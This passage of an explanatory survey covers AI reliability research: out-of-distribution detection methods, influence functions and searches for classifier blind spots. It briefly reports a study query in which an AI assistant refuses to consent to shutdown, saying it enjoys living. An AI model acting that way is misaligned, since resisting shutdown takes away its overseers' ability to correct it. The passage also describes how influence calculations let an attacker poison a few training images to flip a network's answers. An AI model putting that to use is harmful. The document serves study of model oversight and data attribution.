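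The guarantees also leave most questions about causes open. When the open category method raises an alarm, a scientist learns that a specimen's score was above the threshold, but she still has to find out whether it is a new species or a bad photograph. The rare-pattern detector is a little more informative because, as Siddiqui and colleagues observed, it can report which rare pattern set off the alarm. This explanation is faithful because the pattern is what actually triggered the alarm, but it covers nothing else. None of the four methods shows why a classifier chose the answer it gave. Liang's group approached that question separately by tracing predictions back to training examples.

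## Experiments on inputs from unknown categories

Conformal prediction outputs a set of possible labels for each input, but its guarantee does not cover objects of new kinds. Dietterich's team developed its alarm threshold after the method had failed on such objects.

### Why conformal prediction failed

To use conformal prediction, engineers keep some labelled examples out of training and measure how badly the classifier's output fits the true label of each. For a random forest, this misfit could be the share of trees that vote for other labels. Suppose the engineers keep out 99 examples and want the program to output a set of labels that contains the true one 90 per cent of the time. They sort the 99 misfits and take the 90th lowest as a cut-off. For each new input, the program outputs every label whose misfit is no higher than the cut-off.

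Dietterich explained in his 2021 talk that the guarantee is based on ranks. If the new input comes from the same source as the 99 examples, the misfit of its true label is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. It therefore has a 90 per cent chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set includes the true label.

Suppose the cut-off is 0.6, so that a label needs at least 40 per cent of the votes. If an insect gets 55 per cent for one species and 42 per cent for another, the program outputs both. If the votes are spread evenly over ten species, the set is empty and the program gives no label. For an insect of a new species, the empty set is the only correct output, because every available label is wrong. But the guarantee covers only the misfit of the true label, so it doesn't apply to a new species, whose true label isn't on the list.

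According to the progress report in Kumar, the method achieved its stated accuracy on known categories and rarely declined to answer. On new categories, random forests gave what the team called "terrible results", growing more confident in wrong labels as the training data increased. A deep network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles, had similar trouble with NetHack images.

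The report contains no figures and does not explain the effect of more data. One possible reason is that more data make the trees in a forest more alike, so they also agree more often about inputs unlike their training data. The team was preparing a paper on these results for a 2017 conference, but Kumar's list of publications does not include one.

### Confident errors and requests for help

This failure matters for safety because many plans for safe AI depend on a system asking a person for help when it is unsure. A classifier that confidently labels a new species as a known one will not ask, just as the classifier in Weld's example would not ask about the white dog. Hendrycks and Gimpel made the same argument about a medical program that confidently diagnoses cases it should pass to a doctor.

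Dietterich (2017), in *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence*, listed driving, power grids and autonomous weapons among the uses in which AI has to cope with unknown unknowns. In the interview in Kumar, he described a robot that would predict the situations its actions could lead to before it acted. If one looked alien, the robot would take a safety action and ask for help. It would need a detector for alien situations because it might be highly confident in its next action even when a situation was alien.

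The problem had already affected Dietterich's work on insects. *AI in Open Worlds* (Dietterich, 2024), a set of slides reviewing the field, describes a classifier that his group trained on 54 kinds of freshwater insects and similar animals. It was about 90 per cent accurate on those, but the United States has about 1,200 species of freshwater insects, and samples also contain leaves and rubbish. In 2011 the group estimated that a detector set to reject a fifth of the known kinds would miss a fifth of the new ones. Dietterich concluded that the classifier was unusable until somebody solved this problem.

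The team's guaranteed alarm threshold was of little use with a poor detector, so they also needed better anomaly scores for deep networks. Several other groups were working on the same problem.

### OpenMax

Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, working independently at the University of Colorado, added an "unknown" category to a trained network. Their method, OpenMax, has three steps:

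- For each known category, average the network's raw scores over the training images it classified correctly. The result is a typical pattern. A hammerhead shark, for example, also raises the scores for other sharks and for whales.
- For a new image, measure how far its scores lie from the typical patterns of the ten leading categories. Compare each distance with those of the most unusual training images in that category, to estimate the chance that the new image does not belong.
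- Move a corresponding part of each leading category's score to "unknown", and apply the softmax to all the scores.

The system rejects an image if "unknown" wins or if the winning category has too small a share.

Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on AlexNet with 80,000 images: 50,000 photographs from the network's 1,000 categories, 15,000 from other categories, and 15,000 "fooling" images that people cannot recognise but networks classify with confidence. OpenMax handled 3,450 more images correctly than a simple threshold on the network's confidence did, or about 4 per cent of the total. The fooling images probably made this gain easier, because an image built to raise one category's score seldom reproduces the whole pattern of related scores. They acknowledged that OpenMax would usually miss a close variant of a known category, such as an unfamiliar kind of shark.

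### The softmax baseline

The simplest detector uses the confidence score that a network already produces. Hendrycks and Gimpel flagged inputs whose highest softmax probability was low. NVIDIA donated graphics processors to them, and their acknowledgements do not mention FLI.

The paper found that a digit classifier was 91 per cent confident, on average, about random noise, so its confidence was useless as a probability of being right. The confidence was still fairly good for detecting noise, because a detector only has to rank inputs, and genuine digits usually received even higher confidence than the noise did. The AUC for separating digits from noise was 0.90. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, the AUC for separating its usual images from photographs of scenes was 0.95.

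The detector did worse when the new inputs resembled the old ones. When Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a text classifier on 15 newsgroup topics and tested it on five others, the AUC was 0.75. A program that labelled parts of speech in newspaper articles could barely distinguish them from blog posts, with an AUC of 0.61.

They also tried adding a second part to the network, which learned to reconstruct the input, and a third, which learned to recognise abnormal inputs partly from errors in the reconstruction. On speech with background noise or in another language, this raised the average AUC from 0.80 to 0.97. According to Dietterich, the designer of a self-driving van had already used reconstruction in the early 1990s to judge when to distrust the van's steering. He also notes that very few people have made the approach work with deep networks.

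According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), Hendrycks and Gimpel coined the term "out-of-distribution detection", and their simple detector was still not easy to beat five years later.

### ODIN

*Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) improved the softmax detector without retraining the network. The National Science Foundation funded the work. Shiyu Liang and Yixuan Li are different people from Percy Liang and Fuxin Li, who held FLI grants.

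Their detector, ODIN, divides the raw scores by a large number *T*, called the temperature, before applying the softmax. This changes which images look most normal. For example, a network with three categories might give a photograph of a dog scores of 10 for "dog", 9 for "cat" and 0 for "lorry", and an unfamiliar image scores of 6, 4 and 4. With the ordinary softmax, the largest share is 73 per cent for the dog and 79 per cent for the unfamiliar image, so the dog looks less normal. With a temperature of 1,000, the largest shares become 33.46 and 33.38 per cent, so the dog looks more normal.

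At a high temperature, the result depends on how far the leading score is above the average of the others. A dog resembles a cat, so its top score is only slightly above the runner-up, but it is far above the average because a dog looks nothing like a lorry. The results differ only slightly between inputs, but a detector uses only their order.

ODIN then changes each pixel slightly in the direction that makes the network more confident in its answer. An attacker would use the same calculation to make the network less confident in the correct answer. Familiar images tend to gain more confidence from this change than unfamiliar ones, which separates the two groups further. In the best-known result, both detectors were set to accept 95 per cent of the usual images for a network trained on CIFAR-10. The softmax detector also accepted 34.7 per cent of images cropped from another collection, Tiny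 ImageNet, while ODIN accepted 4.3 per cent.

However, Liang and colleagues chose the temperature and the size of the pixel changes using 1,000 images from each collection they later tested on. As *Generalized ODIN* (2020) points out, this gave the original method a different setting for each source of unfamiliar images. A developer who can't predict what unfamiliar inputs will appear has no such images to tune on. Liang and colleagues reported that the choice of tuning images made little difference, but their main results used the separate settings.

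### Outlier Exposure

The clearest link between this research and FLI is *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018). The paper acknowledges an unnamed FLI grant, probably Dietterich's.

They started from the observation that unfamiliar images are easy to collect, even if nobody can collect the particular ones a system will meet. They first trained a classifier as usual. Then they trained it further on a mixture of its own images and a varied collection from the web, and penalised it for having an opinion about the web images. For a classifier with *k* categories, the loss to minimise was

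average of −log *p*ᵧ(*x*) + 0.5 × average of −(1/*k*) Σᵢ log *pᵢ*(*x*′),

where *x* is one of the classifier's own images, *y* its true category and *x*′ a web image. The second part is smallest when every category receives the same share, so a classifier with ten categories learns to give each of them 10 per cent. Finally, the researchers used the largest softmax share as the detector, just as Hendrycks and Gimpel had done.

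This differs from training a detector on one kind of attack, as Li and Li did, because the web images are varied. Hendrycks and colleagues found that variety was essential. Adding random noise to ordinary images did not help the classifier detect other kinds of unfamiliar input. A house-number classifier trained with only natural photographs as outliers became better at detecting emojis, so it had learned something more general than what those photographs look like.

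### Comparing the results

The last three methods can be roughly compared because all three studies used photographs of scenes to test networks trained on CIFAR-10. The first study took its photographs from the SUN collection, and the other two took theirs from LSUN.

| Method | Network | Scenes | AUC of softmax baseline | AUC of new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and Gimpel | Wide ResNet | SUN | 0.95 | – |
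| ODIN | DenseNet | LSUN, reduced in size | 0.954 | 0.992 |
| ODIN | Wide ResNet | LSUN, reduced in size | 0.847 | 0.870 |
| Outlier Exposure | Wide ResNet | LSUN | 0.891 | 0.976 |

The same baseline scored between about 0.85 and 0.95, depending on the network and the images. That range is wider than the gain from either new method, so the table cannot show which of the two is better. Hendrycks and colleagues considered their results not directly comparable with ODIN's because they had not tuned their detector to each test collection. OpenMax is missing from the table because Bendale and Boult used much larger images and a different measure.

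### When unfamiliar images look more likely

Dietterich argued in the Kumar interview that researchers had to abandon or greatly modify "discriminative" training, in which a classifier learns only to tell its known categories apart. An obvious alternative was a generative model, which learns how probable each possible image is and so should give a low probability to anything unlike its training data.

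*Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) describes models trained on CIFAR-10 that assigned higher probabilities to photographs of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images. Hendrycks and colleagues independently saw the same effect in a different model, PixelCNN++. Its AUC for detecting house numbers was 0.158, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

A biased coin shows how this can happen. If a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, the most likely sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, which is about 11 million times as likely as any particular sequence with 60 heads and 40 tails. But anyone who saw 100 heads would suspect a different coin, because there are vastly more sequences with about 60 heads. An exact result can therefore be more probable than others without being typical, and the same problem arises with an image made of thousands of numbers.

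The group that discovered the effect suspected that the models had learned simple properties of the pixels rather than what the pictures showed. They thought generative models could still be useful for detection, since other scores and training methods had worked better. For example, Outlier Exposure raised the AUC for house numbers from 0.158 to 0.758. But replacing a classifier with a model of the data was not enough to solve Dietterich's problem.

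### Were the tests too easy?

House numbers and photographs of animals differ in colour, texture and framing, so a detector can tell them apart without recognising that an object is new. In a stream survey, however, a new insect comes from the same net as the known ones, and the same camera photographs it against the same background. High scores on very different collections might therefore be weak evidence of how well a detector would work in such a survey.

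Some of the original studies contain evidence for this objection. Liang and colleagues divided the 100 image categories of CIFAR-100 into 80 known and 20 unknown ones. With DenseNet, the softmax baseline had an AUC of 0.766 and ODIN 0.778. When ODIN accepted 95 per cent of the known images, it also accepted 81 per cent of the unknown ones.

Outlier Exposure had the same difficulty. For a network trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on CIFAR-10, it raised the AUC only from 0.754 to 0.757. A network trained on 365 kinds of scenes detected house numbers almost perfectly after exposure, but for 69 other kinds of scenes its AUC rose only from 0.615 to 0.631. Training on varied other images apparently did not teach these networks to distinguish known categories from similar unknown ones.

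But a low score on similar categories does not always indicate danger. CIFAR-10 has a "truck" category, and CIFAR-100 has one for pickup trucks. If a network trained on CIFAR-10 calls a pickup a truck, the test counts this as a failure to detect a new category, though most people would accept the answer. Whether this matters depends on the use. A self-driving car can still avoid a pickup that it classifies as a truck, but a biologist's species count would be wrong if the network grouped two similar insect species together.

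According to Dietterich's 2024 slides, Vaze and colleagues later built benchmarks from bird species, aircraft and ImageNet categories, and graded the unknown categories by how close they were in meaning to the known ones. They argued that a carefully trained ordinary classifier was enough, using its largest raw score to detect unknown categories. The raw score retains the overall level of the scores, which the softmax discards. Dietterich puts the AUC of this detector between 0.73 and 0.91, so it still misses many new objects or raises many false alarms.

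Dietterich's student Risheek Garrepalli compared several scores on 80 known and 20 unknown categories from CIFAR-100:

| Anomaly score | AUC |
|---|---|
| Largest raw score | 0.72 |
| Spread of the softmax shares (entropy) | 0.68 |
| Largest softmax share | 0.67 |
| Isolation Forest on the network's activations | 0.51 |
| Local outlier factor on the network's activations | 0.44 |

Isolation Forest, the winner of the team's own benchmark study, did no better than guessing on the activations of a deep network.

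### The familiarity hypothesis

Dietterich and his colleague Alex Guyer proposed an explanation in 2022. They trained a network on six of the ten CIFAR-10 categories and examined its activations for images from all ten. Training had pulled the known categories away from the centre of the activation space in different directions. Most images from the four new categories stayed near the centre, and the rest overlapped with the known categories. This probably explains why Isolation Forest failed, since it searches for isolated points and most of the new images were near the centre.

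A network's raw score for category *k* is a weighted sum of its last-layer activations,

*ℓₖ* = *w*₁ₖ*z*₁ + *w*₂ₖ*z*₂ + …,

where each *z* is the output of one learned feature and is never negative. According to the familiarity hypothesis, an unfamiliar object receives a low score because it activates fewer of the features that the network learned for its known categories. The network does not notice what is new about the object. It only fails to find what it knows.

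Suppose the score for "horse" adds up three features, which respond to hooves, a mane and a long face. An ordinary horse produces values of 4, 3 and 5, for a score of 12. An elephant produces 2, 0 and 1, and the detector flags its score of 3, although no feature has responded to the trunk. The detector would miss a horse with wings, which would still score 12, and might wrongly flag a horse whose hooves are hidden behind a wall, which would score only 8. Dietterich mentions both weaknesses, using an elephant with wings as his example of a new object that goes unnoticed.

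To test the hypothesis, Dietterich and Guyer used photographs with each object's outline already marked. They blurred the object, left the background sharp, and recorded how each feature's output changed. If the output fell, the feature had been responding to something on the object, and if it rose, to something's absence. They also noted whether each feature counted for or against the leading category.

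As the hypothesis predicts, most of the largest raw score came from features that responded to the object and counted in favour of the category. The researchers found similar results for vision transformers, a newer design of image network. The experiment is good evidence of what makes up the score, but weaker evidence of why any particular object scores low, because a sharp photograph containing a blurred object is itself unlike the training data.

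Dietterich concluded that recognising new things requires some measure of distance, or a model of which features normally occur together. Such a model could detect that wings do not belong on a horse if the network had a feature for wings. But a network trained only to separate six categories is unlikely to learn features that do not help separate them. If it represents a new object exactly as it represents a known one, no detector that uses this representation can tell them apart.

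### Larger models and language models

In his 2024 review, Dietterich therefore looked to foundation models, which are large models trained on very broad data. He gave the example of a Onewheel, a one-wheeled electric board that a self-driving car's system might not have seen before. It would also be new to a foundation model, but the model should have the features to represent it and separate it from known objects. A 2026 comparison by Ding and colleagues, which used tables of numbers rather than images, is consistent with this, since the leading detector had also learned from many other datasets in advance.

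For language models, detecting unusual text is different from detecting missing knowledge. Hendrycks and colleagues tested small language models trained on newspaper articles, measuring how well each model predicted emails, reviews and other kinds of text. Exposure to Wikipedia articles raised the average AUC from 0.81 to 0.99 for a model that predicted whole words, and from 0.78 to 0.86 for one that predicted single characters. These are good results for detecting a change of style or source.

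These experiments do not show that a language model could detect when it lacks an answer. A detector of unusual text may miss a question about an invented scientist, because the question can be written in ordinary English, and may flag a badly spelled question that the model can answer. A language model also has no fixed list of categories from which an answer could be missing, so the open category problem does not apply in its original form.

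Dietterich made a related distinction in 2024. He expected large language models to represent nearly everything their designers know about, which would help detect and diagnose anomalies, but he warned that their learned knowledge may be unreliable. For example, a model may have many features for describing a scientist's life and still be wrong about what she discovered.

The familiarity hypothesis suggests one way this could go wrong, though Dietterich and Guyer tested it only on images. If a language model answers only when the parts of a question are familiar, it should decline a question about an unknown name. But it might still answer one about a famous scientist and a prize she never won, because the name and the prize are both familiar and only the combination is false. Testing this requires looking inside the model, as researchers later did when they studied internal features for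 known and unknown names.

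## Tracing predictions to training data and searching for blind spots

Researchers can also study a network's errors without examining its internal features. Liang's group at Stanford estimated which training examples contributed most to a prediction. Weld's group at the University of Washington looked for a classifier's high-confidence errors while using as few human labels as possible.

FLI helped fund both. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) acknowledges a "Future of Life Research Award" and a Microsoft fellowship. Kumar does not list the paper among the publications from Liang's grant, although the interview on the same page describes the method.

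### What if one example had been missing?

Many explanation methods take the trained model as given and identify which parts of an input affected its answer. Koh and Liang asked how the answer would change if one example had been missing from the training data. They could have tested this by deleting each example, training again and comparing the results, but a collection of 55,000 examples would require 55,000 training runs. Instead, they estimated the effect with influence functions, a technique that statisticians developed mainly in the 1970s and 1980s.

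Suppose that training has found the parameters *θ* with the lowest average loss over *n* examples. If one example *z* receives slightly more weight, the best values of the parameters move a little. The effect on the loss for a test case, per unit of added weight, is

*I*(*z*, *z*ₜₑₛₜ) = −∇*L*(*z*ₜₑₛₜ, *θ*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*, *θ*).

The terms, from right to left, are:

- ∇*L*(*z*, *θ*), the gradient of the loss on the training example. It measures how strongly the example pulls on each parameter. An example that the model already fits well has little pull.
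- *H*⁻¹, the inverse of the Hessian. The Hessian *H* describes how sharply the average loss curves as the parameters move away from their best values. Its inverse converts the pull into a movement, which is small in directions where the other examples resist.
- ∇*L*(*z*ₜₑₛₜ, *θ*), the gradient of the loss on the test case. It converts the movement into a change in that loss.

The minus sign is there because the parameters move in the direction that reduces the loss on *z*. Removing an example lowers its weight by 1/*n*, so the test loss changes by about −*I*/*n*.

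For a model with one parameter, the whole calculation fits on a few lines. Suppose a program predicts a taxi ride's duration in minutes as *θ* times its distance in kilometres, and its loss is half the squared error. The training data are 100 rides of 2 kilometres, of which 99 took 6 minutes and a clerk mistakenly recorded the other as 16 minutes. The value of *θ* that minimises the total loss is 3.05.

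For the mistaken entry, the program predicts 6.1 minutes, an error of 9.9, so the gradient is −2 × 9.9 = −19.8. The Hessian is the average squared distance, which is 4. Removing the entry should change *θ* by −(1/100) × 19.8/4 = −0.0495, to 3.0005. Retraining without the entry gives exactly 3.

Suppose a test ride of 4 kilometres took 10 minutes. The program predicts 12.2 minutes, and the gradient of the test loss is 8.8. The influence is −8.8 × ¼ × (−19.8) = 43.56, so removing the mistaken entry should lower the test loss by 0.44. The true reduction is 0.42. The estimate is close because one ride in 100 has little effect on *θ*. With only three correct rides and one mistaken one, the formula would put the new *θ* at 3.31, although the right value is still 3.

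A network with a million parameters has a Hessian with a trillion entries, which is far too large to invert. Koh and Liang instead approximated the product of *H*⁻¹ and the test gradient by repeatedly multiplying the Hessian by a list of numbers, which a program can do without writing out the whole matrix. They computed this product only once per test case, then combined it with the gradient of each training example.

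The derivation also assumes that the loss has a single lowest point and that training has reached it. Neither is usually true of a neural network. Koh and Liang therefore added a small constant, called damping, to the curvature and tested whether the estimates were still useful.

### Tests against retraining and planted faults

They first compared the estimates with the results of actual retraining. For a simple linear classifier of handwritten digits, they removed in turn each of the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence on one misclassified digit. The predicted and actual changes matched closely. For a convolutional network with 2,616 parameters, they removed each image and continued training from the existing weights instead of starting from scratch. The correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.86 across the 100 most influential images, even though the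 original training had not fully converged.

In another experiment, Koh and Liang reversed the labels on a tenth of 4,147 emails in a spam collection, then simulated a person checking some of the emails and correcting any wrong labels. They ranked the emails by each one's influence on its own loss, an estimate of how much worse the model would do on that email without having trained on it. Checking emails in this order repaired the data faster than checking the highest-loss emails first or checking at random.

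In the experiment closest to an overseer's problem, a model used records of 20,000 diabetic patients to predict whether each patient would return to hospital within 30 days. The data included 24 children under ten, three of whom had returned. Koh and Liang removed 20 of the 21 children who had not returned, leaving four children, three of whom had. The model then misclassified many children in the test data.

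Influence functions made the cause much clearer than the model's weights did, since 14 of the model's 127 features had a larger weight than the one marking a patient as a child. For a misclassified child, the four children in the training data were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patients. A further calculation showed that the feature marking them as children accounted for much of this influence. A hospital's data team could have worked out from this that the model had learned about children from too few cases.

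Koh and Liang had planted the fault themselves, so they knew what to look for. The method also depended on the four remaining children. If they had removed all 24, no child could have appeared in the ranking, because influence functions can rank only examples in the training data.

The same calculation can help an attacker. Koh and Liang used it to alter training images so slightly that a person would not notice. The network distinguished dogs from fish, and only its last layer learned from the 1,800 training images. Changing one training image reversed the network's answer on 57 per cent of the 591 test images it had classified correctly. Changing ten training images for each test image reversed the answer on all but one.

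### Fragile estimates, or a different question?

The 2,616-parameter network was tiny even by 2017 standards. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) repeated the comparison with retraining on larger networks. For each network, they took the test image with the highest loss and ranked its 40 most influential training images twice, by estimated influence and by actual influence. The rank correlation is 1 if the two orders agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated.

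| Network | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.87 | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.63 |
| VGG14 | 0.26 | 0.59 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.36 |

These networks used weight decay, a common training penalty that keeps weights small. Without it, the correlation for the small network fell to 0.35, though some of the networks trained on photographs did better without it. The correlation also depended on the test image. For one with a typical loss, the correlation for ResNet50 on CIFAR-10 was only 0.09.

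On ImageNet, with 1.2 million training photographs, the correlations were below 0.15 for both test images. But retraining was a doubtful standard there. When Basu and colleagues trained the model a little longer without removing any photographs, the loss on one test image fell by 0.679, a change that could easily hide the effect of removing a single photograph.

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, accepted that the estimates match retraining poorly in neural networks, but disputed that they are therefore wrong. They traced most of the mismatch to three differences between what the formula calculates and what retraining does:

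- Retraining from scratch can end at quite different weights, while the formula describes a small move from the present ones.
- Damping keeps the estimate close to the present weights.
- Developers often stop training early, so retraining also includes the effect of training for longer.

The remaining errors, from treating a curve as a straight line and from solving the equations approximately, were at least ten times smaller in most networks. Bae and colleagues report that the estimates closely match another quantity, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), which is roughly the effect of making the current model fit one example less well while keeping its other predictions unchanged.

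In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) still considered the cause of the fragility unclear and examined how researchers validated influence estimates.

The PBRF can help an overseer find mislabelled examples, since she can check each one by reading it. She can't use it to determine whether a model would have made the same mistake if the developers had never bought a certain dataset. Koh and Liang had also left open how to estimate the effect of a group of examples, such as all the patients from one hospital.

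### From small networks to language models

In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) applied the method to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. The largest models it had been applied to before were image networks with 300 million. The team, mostly at Anthropic, approximated the Hessian with a simpler structure that is much faster to invert, and reused each training gradient calculation for dozens of queries.

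In one query, a person asks an AI assistant to consent to being shut down, and the assistant refuses, saying it enjoys living and learning. For a model with 810 million parameters, the 20 most influential passages shared short strings of text with the query but had little to do with its meaning; one was about bishops in colonial America. For the largest model, the most influential passage came from a science-fiction story in which a computer called Hal pleads with the crew to stay. The next described a man close to death in a desert. The largest model's answer seems to have drawn on a theme rather than on particular words.

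This is evidence about where such an answer comes from, but Grosse and colleagues list several reasons for caution. They calculated influence only for the assistant's initial training on text, not for the further training it received afterward. They could search only a fraction of the training text, and included only the weights in one type of layer. They also tested their estimates against the PBRF, but did not establish how well the PBRF captures what happens in training.

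Influence on a typical answer was spread over a great many passages, so no small group of them could count as its cause. Unexpectedly, reversing the order of key phrases reduced a passage's influence almost to zero, so the models generalised less flexibly than their fluent answers suggest.

Grosse and colleagues contrasted their approach with mechanistic interpretability, which starts from a network's components and had mostly dealt with small, simplified models. Influence functions could be applied directly to the behaviour of large models. The team could also attribute influence to particular layers, and found the most abstract patterns mainly in the middle layers. But they expected the method to miss some important events in training, such as the formation of complex circuits, groups of components that carry out a computation together.

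Data attribution is now an active field with no agreed standard of success. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) describes methods that approximate the Hessian, compress gradients, track training, or retrain models on random subsets of the data. Because an exact answer requires retraining, researchers have largely designed and evaluated these methods separately. The study introduces a benchmark of invented facts, so each fact can only come from a document that states it.

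*DataDignity* (2026) follows a similar plan. It gave nine open language models, with roughly 1 to 8 billion parameters, extra training on fabricated articles. It then tested methods for tracing the models' answers to those articles against 11 baselines that only retrieve documents. These baselines matter because a text search may find the source of a fact without any information about how the model learned it. Methods for finding the source of an attitude, like the assistant's reluctance to be shut down, are harder to test because nobody knows the right answer in advance.

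Developers also want to use attribution to choose training data. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that developers should judge attribution methods by how much they improve those choices. It warns that the examples with the most influence in the past are not necessarily the best to train on next, and describes explanation as attribution's distinctive use.

### Searching for confident errors

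Influence functions are used to investigate an error that somebody has already noticed, but a classifier's confident errors usually go unnoticed. Suppose Weld's classifier, trained only on brown and black dogs, confidently labels 5,000 new photographs "not a dog". If 1 per cent of them show white dogs and a person has time to check 50, a random selection will include a white dog only about 40 per cent of the time.

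Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, had already proposed a better way to use the 50 checks. Earlier researchers had paid people to find inputs that would fool a classifier, without automatic help. Lakkaraju's team, at Stanford and Microsoft Research, wanted a program to choose the inputs so that people only had to label them. The paper's acknowledgements mention a Microsoft internship but not FLI.

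Their program first groups inputs with similar features and similar confidence scores. It then treats each group as a slot machine with unknown odds, where finding an error counts as a win. After checking one input from every group, it favours the groups that have yielded the most errors, with a bonus for those it has rarely tried. It also accounts for each group running out of errors as people find them.

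In one test, the training photographs showed only black dogs and non-black cats. The program soon concentrated on groups of white and brown dogs and largely ignored white cats, which the classifier had already been trained on. The program did better than choosing photographs at random, those with the least confident predictions, or those least like the training data.

The method works only if errors cluster and the available features can distinguish those clusters. Lakkaraju and colleagues also counted any error made with more than 65 per cent confidence as a blind spot. Even a classifier with perfectly calibrated confidence will be wrong on 30 per cent of the inputs to which it assigns 70 per cent confidence, so some of these errors were to be expected.

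### Rewarding variety

Bansal and Weld (2018), in *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns*, criticized the earlier method for giving the tenth photograph of the same kind of error as much credit as the first, which leads it to keep searching groups where it has already found many errors. On a collection of cat and dog photographs, the best possible policy under that method mostly returned tabby cats near a cage.

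Their acknowledgements name FLI grant 2015-144577, the National Science Foundation, the Office of Naval Research, a university professorship and Google. Kumar does not list the paper, but the grant number confirms that FLI money supported Weld's work on blind spots.

Bansal and Weld scored a set of discovered errors by how well it covers the inputs the classifier is likely to meet:

*U* = Σₓ *c*ₓ × max *s*(*x*, *q*).

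Here *c*ₓ is the classifier's confidence on input *x*, and *s*(*x*, *q*) is the similarity, from 0 to 1, between *x* and a discovered error *q*. Because of the maximum, only the discovered error most similar to *x* counts.

Suppose the inputs include four white poodles and two white huskies, all with a confidence of 0.9. Similarity is 0.8 between dogs of the same breed and 0.1 between breeds. Once the program has found one poodle, a second adds only 0.9 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.18, because the first already covers most of it. A husky increases coverage by 0.9 for itself and 0.7 for the other husky, so it adds 0.9 × (0.9 + 0.7) = 1.44. The earlier method would credit each dog equally.

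The program does not know which inputs are errors, so it multiplies the coverage an input would add by the estimated probability that the classifier is wrong about it. It starts with an estimate based on the classifier's confidence. Each time a person supplies a label, the program revises the probability for the whole group to

(*λ* × starting estimate + errors found) / (*λ* + inputs checked),

where *λ* sets how much weight the starting estimate keeps. With a starting estimate of 0.1 and *λ* = 2, two errors in three checks would raise the probability to 0.44. The program then picks the input with the highest product and repeats the process until the budget runs out.

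Bansal and Weld tested the method on three collections of text and one of photographs. They compared it with the slot-machine method and with an upper bound, the score of a similar program that knew in advance where all the errors were.

| Data | Gain in coverage over slot-machine method | Share of upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective and objective sentences | 24% | 63% |
| Film reviews | 43% | 59% |
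| Amazon reviews | 42% | 74% |
| Cats and dogs | 46% | 48% |

The new method's gains are large, but they are on the measure it was built to maximise. The slot-machine method, which was built to maximise the number of errors found, did worse on that measure than even checking the least confident predictions first. Bansal and Weld also had to rebuild the slot-machine method and its datasets, because the original code and data were not public. For the photographs, they calculated similarity from raw pixels. Two pictures of the same white dog in different poses may have very different pixels, so a set with varied pixels may not contain many kinds of error.

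### From a list of failures to a cause

The search treats the classifier as a black box, so an overseer can use it on a commercial service. Influence functions, by contrast, require access to the network and its training data. The search produces a list of errors. If these are all photographs of white dogs, the overseer can guess that colour is the problem and collect more such photographs. Bansal and Weld planned to combine the search with explanations of individual predictions, because the list doesn't show why the errors occurred.

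She could also take a white dog from the list and use influence functions to rank the training photographs by their effect on the error. The ranking cannot show the real cause, the lack of white dogs, because it includes only photographs in the training data. But the most influential photographs might be of white cats or sheep, which would support her guess about colour.

The guess could still be wrong. If most of the misclassified dogs were standing in snow, the network might be responding to the background, and the training photographs of sheep might have pale backgrounds too. She could test this by editing the snow out of a photograph and running the classifier again. She would have to examine the network's internal computations to find out how it combines fur, background and shape into an answer.

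## Experiments on the internal mechanisms of networks after 2018

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to identify the components inside a network that produce its output. Researchers at Google and OpenAI began this work on image networks, independently of the FLI grants. Most of it now concerns language models.

### From pictures of neurons to circuits

The first step, feature visualization, came while some of the FLI projects were still running. In this technique, a program generates images that strongly activate one part of a network, to show what that part responds to. *Feature Visualization* (2017) contrasts this with attribution, the search for the parts of an input that affected an answer. The highlighted words in Bansal's beer reviews are an example of attribution. A Google Research (2017) summary, published the same day under the same title, describes what the images revealed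 about GoogLeNet, a standard image network. GoogLeNet's early layers detect edges, and later ones combine these into textures, then patterns, then parts of objects.

A picture of what a component responds to does not show how the network uses it. Olah and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, therefore studied the connections between components as well. They made three claims:

- Networks contain meaningful features. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, such as a curve or a wheel.
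- Weighted connections join features into circuits that people can understand. A circuit is a group of connected features that carries out a computation. One for recognising cars might combine features for windows, bodywork and wheels.
- Similar features and circuits appear in different networks.

In 2021, researchers at Anthropic began applying this approach to transformers, the design behind today's language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, words or pieces of words. For each token, it keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. Attention layers move information from one token to another, and the layers between them process each token separately. The model finally turns the residual stream into a score for every possible next token.

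### Features that share neurons

A neuron is a single unit in a layer, and its output is one of the layer's activations. Networks would be much easier to understand if each neuron stood for one feature, but many neurons respond to several unrelated things. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) attributes this partly to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in the space of activations. Anthropic's researchers had studied superposition in small networks in 2022.

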